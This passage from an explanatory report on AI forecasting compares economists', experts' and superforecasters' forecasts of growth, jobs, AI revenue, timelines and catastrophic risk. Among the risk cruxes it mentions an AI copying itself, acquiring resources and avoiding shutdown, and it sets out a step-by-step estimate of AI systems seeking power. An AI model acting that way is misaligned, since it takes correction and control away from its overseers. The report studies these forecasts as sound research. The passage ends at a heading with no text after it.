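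Each person made a baseline forecast, based on everything they expected of AI, and further forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The scenarios resemble those in LEAP's first survey. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The average economist gave this scenario a 14% chance and the moderate one 47%.

The table shows median forecasts for 2050. Growth is the average annual rate over the preceding five years. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% in January 2025.

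| Group | Growth, baseline | Growth, rapid progress | Participation, baseline | Participation, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The groups' forecasts for 2030 were even closer together, at 2.4% or 2.5% for baseline growth and 3.3% to 3.7% for growth under rapid progress. Growth was 2.4% in the five years to 2025, so the baseline forecasts imply almost no acceleration, but they are higher than most official and private forecasts, which are about 2%.

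One extra percentage point of annual growth makes a large difference over decades. An economy doubles in about 28 years at 2.5% a year, and in about 20 at 3.5%. In the economists' rapid scenario, the US economy would be 25% larger by 2050 than in their baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the study, notes that the country last had a decade of growth above 3.5% between 1992 and 2001. The median forecasts are all far below the 30% annual growth that some writers consider possible.

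The employment forecasts look mild or severe depending on the measure. Economists expected unemployment of 5% in 2050, or 6% after rapid AI progress. But the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, while the labour force participation rate falls when they leave. Under rapid progress, economists expected participation to fall by seven percentage points from its February 2026 level of 62%. They expected a fall of 2.8 points even under slow progress, largely because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues estimate that AI accounts for the remaining 4.2 points, or roughly 10 million people.

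Economists expected such capable AI to change growth so little partly because electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity noticeably. They also noted that power plants and data centres take years to build, and that an ageing population and trade wars could offset some of the gains. People whose growth forecasts were in the top fifth expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

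The survey displayed past growth rates prominently next to the questions, which may also have encouraged caution, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge. They could have tested this by hiding the historical chart from a random half of the participants.

### Do economists disagree about AI or about economics?

Two economists can forecast different growth rates because one thinks rapid AI progress is more likely, or because they disagree about how it would affect the economy. Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts in 2025 and concluded that the main disagreement was about the likelihood of rapid AI progress. Karger and colleagues divided the variance of the forecasts into parts and concluded instead that the main disagreement was about the economic effects.

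Two hypothetical pairs of economists illustrate the method. The first pair disagree only about how likely rapid progress is. One gives it a 10% chance and the other 30%, but both expect growth of 4% if it happens and 2% if it does not. The second pair both give rapid progress a 20% chance but disagree about growth. One expects 5% if rapid progress happens and 2.5% otherwise, and the other expects 3% and 1.5%.

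Even if each economist knew which scenario would occur, they would still be unsure about growth. Suppose this uncertainty has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, or a variance of 2.25. The table divides each pair's total variance into components, then shows the shares that Karger and colleagues found in real economists' forecasts of growth in 2030.

| Source of variance | First pair | Second pair | Real economists |
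|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 2.25 | 2.25 | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0 | 0.40 | 16.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 0.60 | 0.64 | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.04 | 0 | 0.3% |
| Total | 2.89 | 3.29 | 100% |

The 0.40 comes from the second pair's differing growth forecasts. If rapid progress happens, each forecast is one percentage point from their average of 4%, so the variance is 1. If it does not, each is half a percentage point from their average of 2%, so the variance is 0.25. Weighting these variances by the 20% and 80% chances of the two outcomes gives 0.40.

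For the first pair, the variance of their two probabilities is 0.01 and growth differs by two points between the scenarios, which gives 0.01 × 2² = 0.04.

Among the real economists, disagreement about effects accounted for about 50 times as much variance as disagreement about the pace of AI, but most of the variance came from individual uncertainty. For participation in 2050, disagreement about effects made up 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about the pace of AI made up 0.2%.

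The pace of AI progress could still matter. Its share of the variance is small largely because most of these economists think rapid progress would add only about a point to growth. If the first pair expected it to add 20 points instead of two, the same disagreement about its probability would contribute 4.0 to the variance instead of 0.04. In Karger and colleagues' own worked example, two forecasters expect growth of 6% or 8% under rapid progress and about 2% otherwise, and the difference between scenarios produces 89% of the variance. Cunningham's conclusion could therefore be right about a debate that includes people who expect explosive growth.

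The scenarios can also hide disagreement about AI. One economist might imagine "rapid progress" as software that barely meets the description, while another imagines something far more capable. The method counts the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because forecasters described the scenarios in broadly similar ways in their written reasons.

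A comparison with LEAP, which put some of the same questions to its own panel in February 2026, supports their conclusion. LEAP's median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main study, but both groups had a median forecast of 2.5% growth in 2030. The samples differ, so this is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if economists' views about AI had little influence on their growth forecasts.

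### Revenue, use at work and jobs so far

Company revenue provides an earlier test. AI Digest's forecasters predicted the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Annualized revenue is the current rate of sales extended over a full year. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of the error came from the $4.7 billion starting figure that the survey gave forecasters, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the companies' total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The forecasters expected revenue to grow about 3.4-fold from the figure they saw. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have produced a forecast of about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains a little less than half of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold, faster than they expected.

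These forecasters expected more of AI than most people do, but they still underestimated demand for it. They overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when the actual figure was about 0.6%.

OpenAI's own forecast of its annualized revenue at the end of 2026 looks likely to prove too high. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) reports that annualized revenue had passed $40 billion by August, roughly double its level at the end of 2025. Dina's *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (2026) reports that in October the company expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) describes two months without growth and a quarter nearly 20% below the company's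 internal projections. Going from $50 billion to $70 billion would require a 40% increase in December.

OpenAI knew more about its customers and prices than any outside crowd, but it was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had reasons to be optimistic. Outsiders could not be sure of its current revenue. The $50 billion figure was about $20 billion below earlier reports (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Revenue still grew roughly 2.5-fold in 11 months, from about $20 billion to $50 billion. Many of AI Digest's forecasters had assumed two- to threefold annual growth, which was too low for the three companies in 2025 but about right for OpenAI in 2026.

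Forecasts of AI use at work differ widely. The median economist predicted that generative AI would assist with 10.1% of US work hours in 2030, or 24.2% under rapid progress. LEAP's median expert predicted 18%. The starting figures shown to each group can't explain why the economists' forecast was lower, because theirs was higher (3.35% for 2024) than LEAP's (2%).

Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a page for a very small prediction market, also gives LEAP's forecasts of 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027. The revised estimate for November 2024 was already about 4.1%, so LEAP's experts had unknowingly predicted no growth in 2025. The 2027 figure will be a better test if the source doesn't revise its method again.

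Employment data don't yet clearly show whether the economists' forecasts are accurate. Labor force participation fell from 62.6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The economists' baseline forecast for the beginning of 2030 was 61%, so more than a third of the expected decline happened in about a fifth of the time. But participation was already falling as the population aged, and a change over 13 months may not last.

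Research on individual occupations is also divided. Karger and colleagues cite a US study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar decline but no strong link to whether employers had adopted AI. Until researchers can separate AI's effect from other causes, a forecaster could predict the employment rate correctly but be wrong about how AI affected it.

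### Which experts to ask

A forecast of AI's effect on growth combines a forecast of what AI will be able to do with a forecast of how the economy will respond, and the two can come from different people. The table combines economists' and AI experts' figures into rough forecasts of growth in 2050. The AI experts' probabilities for the three scenarios come from LEAP's February 2026 survey, in which their median probability of rapid progress was 23%. The growth forecasts come from the main study. Each result is the average growth across the scenarios, weighted by their probabilities.

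| Whose scenario probabilities | Whose growth forecasts | Growth in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | Economists | 2.6% |
| AI experts | Economists | 2.8% |
| Economists | AI experts | 3.6% |

Replacing the economists' views about AI with those of AI experts adds 0.2 points to forecast growth, while replacing their views about the economy adds a full point. A forecast of growth in 2050 therefore depends more on whom one trusts about the economic response than on whom one trusts about AI progress.

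Economists are the obvious choice to forecast AI's effects on the economy, but their knowledge of how technologies spread is most useful if AI resembles earlier ones. If AI could do most research and run most businesses, the history of electricity might be a poor guide, and people who build AI may know better what such systems could do. The median computer scientist on LEAP expected economic growth of 5% in 2030 under rapid AI progress, compared with 3% for the median economist. Neither profession has a record of scored forecasts about an economy with AI that capable.

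Other questions need narrower knowledge. Forecasting company revenue requires up-to-date accounts and some idea of what customers will pay, so an investor or a sales manager may be more useful than a machine-learning researcher. People who introduce software into large firms know about delays in workplace adoption that developers and economists don't see. Labour economists are better able to judge whether a worker who loses a job will find another or stop looking.

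Virologists can judge whether a model's advice is correct, but the trial suggests they are not necessarily good at predicting what beginners will do with it. Estimating the risk of an outbreak also requires knowledge of past outbreaks, public health and how often people try to cause harm. No single profession covers all of this, which is a reason to ask specialists about separate parts of the problem and have people with good forecasting records combine their answers.

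## Why groups disagree about catastrophic risk from AI

An eight-week laboratory study showed that most forecasters had expected too much of language models, but no experiment can test forecasts that AI will kill a large part of humanity by 2100. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert thought human extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. Participants argued for months, with prizes for persuading people, but both groups changed their views very little.

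### The 2022 forecasts

The tournament asked about two outcomes, catastrophe and extinction. It defined a catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and it counted any fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction. Hadshar gives the median forecasts.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
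| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In relative terms, the groups disagreed most about the near future. The experts' estimated probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only eight times for 2100.

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with one of the organisers, reports that in the first round, before participants saw anyone else's answers, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 6% among experts and 0.5% among superforecasters. The gap later shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts remained far more worried. Karger hesitates to attribute even that change to the debate, because participants were also following the news about AI.

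The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about some risks, but not all. Both groups gave almost identical chances, about 0.004%, that an asteroid or another natural cause would wipe out humanity by 2100. They also largely agreed about global warming. They disagreed most about dangers with little or no historical record, such as AI and nuclear war.

Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Even under the same assumption, the experts' estimate was six times the superforecasters'.

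### Later estimates and their definitions

LEAP's May and June 2026 survey used the same 10% threshold for a catastrophe but asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median expert's answers.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert's overall forecast should normally fall between the two rows. Even the rapid-progress figure for 2100 is slightly below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave without assuming rapid progress. The difference may come from who took part, since LEAP includes many economists and policy researchers, while the tournament's experts included people who study threats to humanity for a living.

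In the same LEAP survey, superforecasters gave a higher chance than experts did to a smaller AI-driven disaster, one that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Someone can think a disaster of that size is likely and still doubt that AI could kill 800 million people.

Other well-known estimates cover different outcomes. In the AI Impacts survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a 10% chance that humanity's long-term potential would be destroyed by 2120. Both definitions would include a future in which AI systems took control but left most people alive. The tournament's questions would count that future as neither a catastrophe nor extinction.

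### An attempt to find the source of the disagreement

Critics of the tournament suspected that the two sides had not engaged properly with each other. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

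The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. The organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%.

The sceptics first read essays making the case for worry, and most also questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Participants debated in an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also held a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

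Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
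| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously, a development outside the project.

The extreme definition of catastrophe does not explain the gap between the groups. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the groups' median forecasts were still far apart, at 1% and 32%.

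Misunderstanding does not seem to explain much of the disagreement either, because each side could summarise most of the other's best arguments. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the concerned group's argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own first argument was that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out.

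A forecaster's estimate can depend on whether they start with what must go wrong for humanity to go extinct or what must go right for it to survive. For example, if extinction requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, the chance of extinction is about 3%. If survival requires five independent things to go right, each with a 50% chance, the chance of extinction is about 97%.

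### What would change each side's mind

Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and might change people's estimates of the risk. Participants then forecast 33 of the most promising, estimating how likely each event was and what they would think of the long-run risk if it happened.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues paired each sceptic with each concerned participant and calculated how much learning the answer would narrow their disagreement on average. For the median pair, the gap would shrink by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

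The effect is small partly because of a rule that all consistent forecasters must follow. Let c be the chance that the event happens, p₁ the forecaster's risk estimate if it does and p₀ the estimate if it does not. The forecaster's present estimate, p, must equal the average of the two:

p = c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₀

In the interview, Karger explains that the sceptics gave the METR finding about a 1% chance and would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. By the formula, their estimate would fall only to about 0.09% if it didn't happen, so they were almost certain that the answer would hardly change their estimate. More generally, someone at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to any event that would raise their estimate to 1%.

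The concerned group would have found a negative result more informative, since it would mean several years of progress had passed without this danger appearing. Their other important cruxes included progress in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A long war between major powers also mattered to them, presumably because it could set off a race to build more powerful AI. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real cases of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds.

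AI's near-term economic effects and most measures of its capabilities were weak cruxes, so the superforecasters' poor predictions of benchmark scores would not, on their own, have changed most of these sceptics' views much.

The 5% figure applies to one question at a time. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how people would react to several surprises together, so the combined events of 2023 to 2030 could close more of the gap.

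The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median forecast of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned participants. The organisers also asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

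The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Many sceptics evidently thought AI could become very capable this century and still take hundreds of years to gain that much power.

### What researchers can score before 2100

Waiting until 2100 would not settle the disagreement. The superforecasters gave a 99.62% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by then, and the experts gave 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1. No one could score the forecasts after an extinction, although that outcome would favour the experts by about 8 to 1.

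*Improving judgments of existential risk*, a proposal for new forecasting tournaments, argues that long-run debates tend to stall because there is no reliable way to weigh conflicting claims. Researchers can still score forecasts on related short-run questions and check whether forecasts are consistent. For example, a forecaster shouldn't rate extinction by 2050 as more likely than extinction by 2100.

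For its long-run questions, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. Suppose someone thought the chance of extinction was 10% but predicted medians of 4% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. The actual medians were 3% and 0.38%, so the predictions missed by 1 and 0.62 percentage points. The person's score would depend on those misses, not on whether 10% was a sensible estimate.

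The method rests on the assumption that if everyone is trying to be accurate, the best way to predict their answers is to work out what the evidence supports. But it can also reward conformity, because forecasters gain nothing from noticing something important that everyone else has missed, and they can score well by knowing the group's opinions without understanding AI.

The results partly support this objection. Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts, but Hadshar explains that this was because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have known what their colleagues would say.

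People with high reciprocal scores also gave lower estimates of risk. Only five AI experts ranked in the top fifth, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Hadshar argues that the lower estimates would deserve more weight if skill at reciprocal scoring correlated with accuracy over many decades, but there is too little evidence to tell whether it does.

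Another possible explanation is that people often assume others think as they do. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. Because most participants gave low risk estimates, this assumption would have led worried forecasters to make larger errors than unworried ones when predicting others' views, whoever was right about AI.

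### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about risk

Once 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of several long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result doesn't show that the two sides are equally credible about 2100. Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. Even on AI, worried and unworried people had often made similar short-run forecasts, and similar forecasts get similar scores. Karger had already compared the most worried third of participants with the least worried third and found hardly any short-run questions on which their median forecasts differed much. In 2024, he correctly predicted that the results would be muddled.

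Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation for why the most worried participants made extreme forecasts only about the distant future. People may look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. This is possible, but someone who sincerely expects slow progress followed by very fast progress would make similar forecasts. As Karger points out in the interview, the beginning of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line.

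### Testing the case for superforecasters

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within a year. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a forum post, cites a literature review that found no good data on whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range questions. Short-range track records also don't cleanly separate the two sides, since several of the concerned participants had strong public records too, according to Rosenberg and colleagues.

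A second argument is that superforecasters handle small probabilities better. They were willing to use them, and put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million. But nobody knows how well calibrated such forecasts are. If each event in a set has a one-in-a-billion chance, almost certainly none will happen, and the results will not show whether one in a billion was a better forecast than one in a million.

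Answers about tiny risks also depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. The public's median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI fell from 2% to one in 30 million once they saw a list of the odds of other unlikely events. Their median for extinction from any cause also fell sharply. When the researchers later removed the smallest odds from the list, several people chose the smallest figure left. They probably meant "extremely unlikely" rather than a particular number.

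Reference figures can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about one in 300,000, she revised her guess to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. At the time of the interview, nobody had tested whether similar figures would change the superforecasters' or experts' estimates of AI risk, so both groups' estimates could be much too high.

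When the experts forecast natural extinction, they had historical data to work from and gave tiny probabilities that matched the superforecasters'. This suggests that they don't exaggerate small risks in general, though their 3% for AI could still be an exaggeration of a much smaller risk.

The third argument is that people who already fear AI are more likely to study its risks. This probably raises the experts' average. But Karger describes selection effects in both groups, and some of them would narrow the gap between the groups. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they did not believe the risks were serious, so those who joined may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. The most worried experts may also have stayed away because they preferred to spend the time reducing the danger.

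### Testing the case for experts

Experts should know more about how AI systems work and how they might cause harm, but this advantage may have been modest in the tournament. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. But he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants, and Rosenberg and colleagues report that the experts included well-published researchers from leading laboratories.

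McCluskey describes one case in which technical knowledge clearly changed a participant's mind. The participant had thought it was a mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect, until McCluskey pointed him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject. But the participant probably had other doubts that he did not get round to describing. The organisers had spread the debate over 59 questions, and McCluskey would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements about AI.

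Other exchanges were unproductive. Karger recalls an expert who cited Ord's book as the basis for a forecast. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence.

The 2023 project fixed several of these problems. It dealt only with AI, its concerned participants had been recommended as clear advocates, and the sceptics could question leading specialists. The sceptics' median still rose by only 0.02 percentage points, so they do not seem to have been sceptical merely because nobody had explained the danger to them.

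The experts' better record on AI capabilities is evidence in their favour, and it extends beyond benchmarks. The median expert expected the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 to cost about $65 million, while the median superforecaster expected $35 million. A leak in 2023 suggested that training GPT-4 had already cost $63 million. This record is more relevant to how soon powerful AI will arrive than to whether such AI would kill people, which was the larger disagreement in both projects.

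The experts' third argument is that past frequencies are a poor guide to unprecedented events. Both sides of the 2023 debate still relied on history. The sceptics started by observing that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans had led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Neither comparison is close, since those mammals did not design the humans who displaced them, and people have never built anything more capable than themselves. Rejecting both comparisons removes a reason for a very low estimate but gives no reason for any particular high one.

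An expert can instead break the danger into steps. Hadshar describes an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for the years up to 2070:

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps happen |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems capable enough to be dangerous | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to use them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% |
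| Some systems seek power in ways that do very large damage, such as over $1 trillion | 65% |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 14%. Lowering each by 20 percentage points gives 2.4%. Knowing the mechanisms helps an expert choose the steps, but the result depends on four personal judgements that nobody can check against a record.

### Should an outsider defer?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, far above both groups in the tournament. He considered several reasons to dismiss their forecasts. Bad incentives did not seem a good reason, since most of the prizes did not depend on forecasts of extinction. Both groups had also given sensible answers to questions with good historical data.

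He made some allowance for the tournament's age, because it took place before the release of ChatGPT. On Metaculus, the forecast of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% in the following year. The same proportional rise would have taken the superforecasters from about 2% to about 5%. This adjustment seems too large, at least for the less worried superforecasters, since the sceptics in the 2023 project hardly changed their estimates after GPT-4 came out.

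Alexander then describes two ways to respond to disagreement. One is to keep whatever probability seems right after considering the experts' views. The other is to defer to the experts, since he wants vaccine skeptics to defer to expert opinion and thinks he should follow the same rule. He compromised by lowering his estimate to between 20% and 25%.

Alexander did not change his estimate further, mainly because McCluskey's account made the sceptics' arguments sound weak. That account is limited evidence, since McCluskey was only one participant and saw only part of the debate. Alexander had also suggested that a few months of discussion, shared with many other topics, was too little for people new to the subject. The 2023 sceptics had more time and better guidance, and their final median forecast was 0.12%.

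Commenters on the institute's summary disagreed about what to conclude from this. One, a superforecaster who had worked on the 2022 tournament, argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if careful people with good forecasting records find such an argument unpersuasive, others should probably not trust it much. A participant replied that the organisers had picked these particular people because they were sceptical. The superforecaster answered that the 2022 superforecasters had not been picked for their scepticism, and they had not been persuaded either.

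The reply about selection seems right for the 2023 project, but the 2022 result is still a reason to doubt very high estimates. The sceptics also failed to persuade the experts, many of whom had thought about the subject for years, and by the same reasoning this should lower confidence in estimates close to zero.

### What an average would assume

Someone who can't choose between the groups might average their estimates. The table shows the results of two methods, the ordinary mean and the average of the log-odds.

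| Estimates | Less worried group | More worried group | Mean | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 2023 project, existential catastrophe | 0.12% | 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |

The choice between the mean and the log-odds average makes little difference for the tournament but changes the 2023 figure sixfold. The mean suits someone who thinks each group has an even chance of being right about how the world works, while the log-odds average suits someone who regards the two figures as imprecise measurements of the same risk. Neither 2023 result represents the opinion of a wider population, because the organisers deliberately recruited people with opposing views.

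Giving the groups equal weight also assumes that they are equally reliable. Giving each person in the tournament equal weight would not avoid the problem. Superforecasters were 88 of the 117 people behind its two extinction figures, so they would get three-quarters of the weight only because more of them took part.

Taking any average of the two figures also assumes that the truth lies between them, and Karger warns against that assumption. Both groups' estimates could be too high if people in general overstate tiny risks, or too low if the groups underestimate how powerful AI will become, as they underestimated its progress on benchmarks.

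Karger recommends testing a decision with each group's estimate separately. If the decision is the same at 0.38% and at 3%, there is no need to average them. The tournament's organisers posed one such decision when they asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different threats to humanity. Both groups gave the largest share to preventing threats from AI.

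## Online communities, markets and public figures on AI timelines

How urgently people need to prepare for dangerous AI depends partly on when very capable systems will arrive. Online forecasters revise their dates as news comes in, bond investors bet indirectly on the timing, and company leaders and their critics make public predictions.

### Metaculus and its dates for general AI

Metaculus users enter a probability for yes-or-no questions and draw a probability curve over the possible answers for questions about dates or quantities. Metaculus combines these forecasts into its "community prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. A second version, the "Metaculus prediction", gives more weight to users with good records and makes the result more extreme.

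Most users make few forecasts. On 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, 2,052 people made 10,497 forecasts, or about five each.

Metaculus has two main questions about general AI. The easier one asks when a single system will pass a set of language, mathematics and video-game tests. The harder one requires, among other things, a long Turing test and the ability to assemble a complicated model car. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the site's average forecast in 2020 put general AI about 50 years away, but that by December 2024 forecasters gave it a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* still listed a Metaculus forecast of "weakly general" AI by 2028 as pending.

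AI researchers revised their forecasts later than Metaculus forecasters did, and by less. In the AI Impacts surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task barely changed until 2023, when it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Part of the remaining gap between the two groups comes from their definitions, since a system could pass Metaculus's tests and still be worse or more expensive than people at many tasks.

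Metaculus's forecast moved about 40 years earlier between 2020 and 2024. A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next year should move it now, so a change this large suggests that the 2020 forecast was much too late, unless the 2024 forecast was much too early. Neither question had resolved by 2024, so the speed of the revision doesn't show that Metaculus was more accurate than the researchers.

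### Metaculus's record on AI questions

Metaculus (2023) examined its accuracy on resolved AI questions. For questions about dates and quantities, it used the continuous ranked probability score, which treats one forecast as many yes-or-no forecasts ("Will the answer be below 10?", "Will it be below 11?" and so on) and averages their Brier scores. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Questions | Community prediction | Metaculus prediction | Baseline |
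|---|---|---|---|
| 64 yes-or-no questions | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
| 88 dates and quantities | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

The baseline is a forecast of 50% on the yes-or-no questions and an equal chance for every possible answer on the others.

An earlier analysis of fewer questions had concluded that the community's score of 0.237 was close to chance. Metaculus replied that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can score badly on hard questions. For example, someone who correctly gives events a 40% chance will average 0.24. In simulations that assumed the community was perfectly calibrated, it scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

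This is good evidence that the community was not just guessing, but always forecasting 50% is an easy baseline to beat. If three in ten of the questions had resolved "yes", a person who forecast 30% every time would have scored 0.21, about the same as the community.

The scores also average each forecast over the life of its question, so they include forecasts made shortly before the answer was known. A year before resolution, the community's average Brier score was 0.145 on 334 questions of all kinds but 0.254 on 13 questions about AI. The Metaculus prediction, which weights forecasters by past accuracy, scored 0.107 on the same 13. Thirteen questions are too few to show that this weighting solves the problem, and far too few to judge a forecast of general AI years ahead.

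Extremizing did not improve forecasts of dates and quantities. One of the analysis's authors explained in a comment that the community had been overconfident on its worst questions and that extremizing made those errors larger.

Metaculus forecasters later underestimated AI, but their early errors were more mixed. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (2021) found that they had been overconfident and had erred in both directions. Open Philanthropy (2023) describes the analysis as weak, inconclusive evidence of a bias toward predicting faster progress.

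### Why market prices on distant events are hard to read

Traders lose money when they are wrong, so they have a reason to be careful. But market prices are a poor guide to what traders believe about questions that won't be settled for many years.

Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2040 if general AI exists by then. A trader thinks the chance is 60% and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar in 14 years is worth about 58 cents to her today, so she should pay at most 35 cents for "yes". She should pay at most 23 cents for "no", which is equivalent to a "yes" price of 77 cents. She does better by not trading at any price between 35 and 77 cents, so we can infer very little about her opinion from a price of 50 cents. An exchange that pays interest on traders' deposits can narrow this range, and she might also buy if she expects to sell at a profit before 2040.

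When few people trade in a market, one person with a modest sum can move the price, and the profit from correcting it may be too small to interest anyone who knows the subject well.

Traders must predict how someone will interpret a market's rules. Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that markets and Metaculus cover few questions and that people exploit the wording. For example, a market contract with the same rule as LEAP's Millennium Prize question would pay traders who bet "no" for 2027, despite the Navier–Stokes proof.

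Traders also couldn't collect on a contract that pays out after human extinction, so its price would stay near zero even if they all thought extinction was likely. A contract that pays out if AI makes everyone rich has a milder version of this problem, because an extra dollar would matter much less to the winners.

### The argument from interest rates

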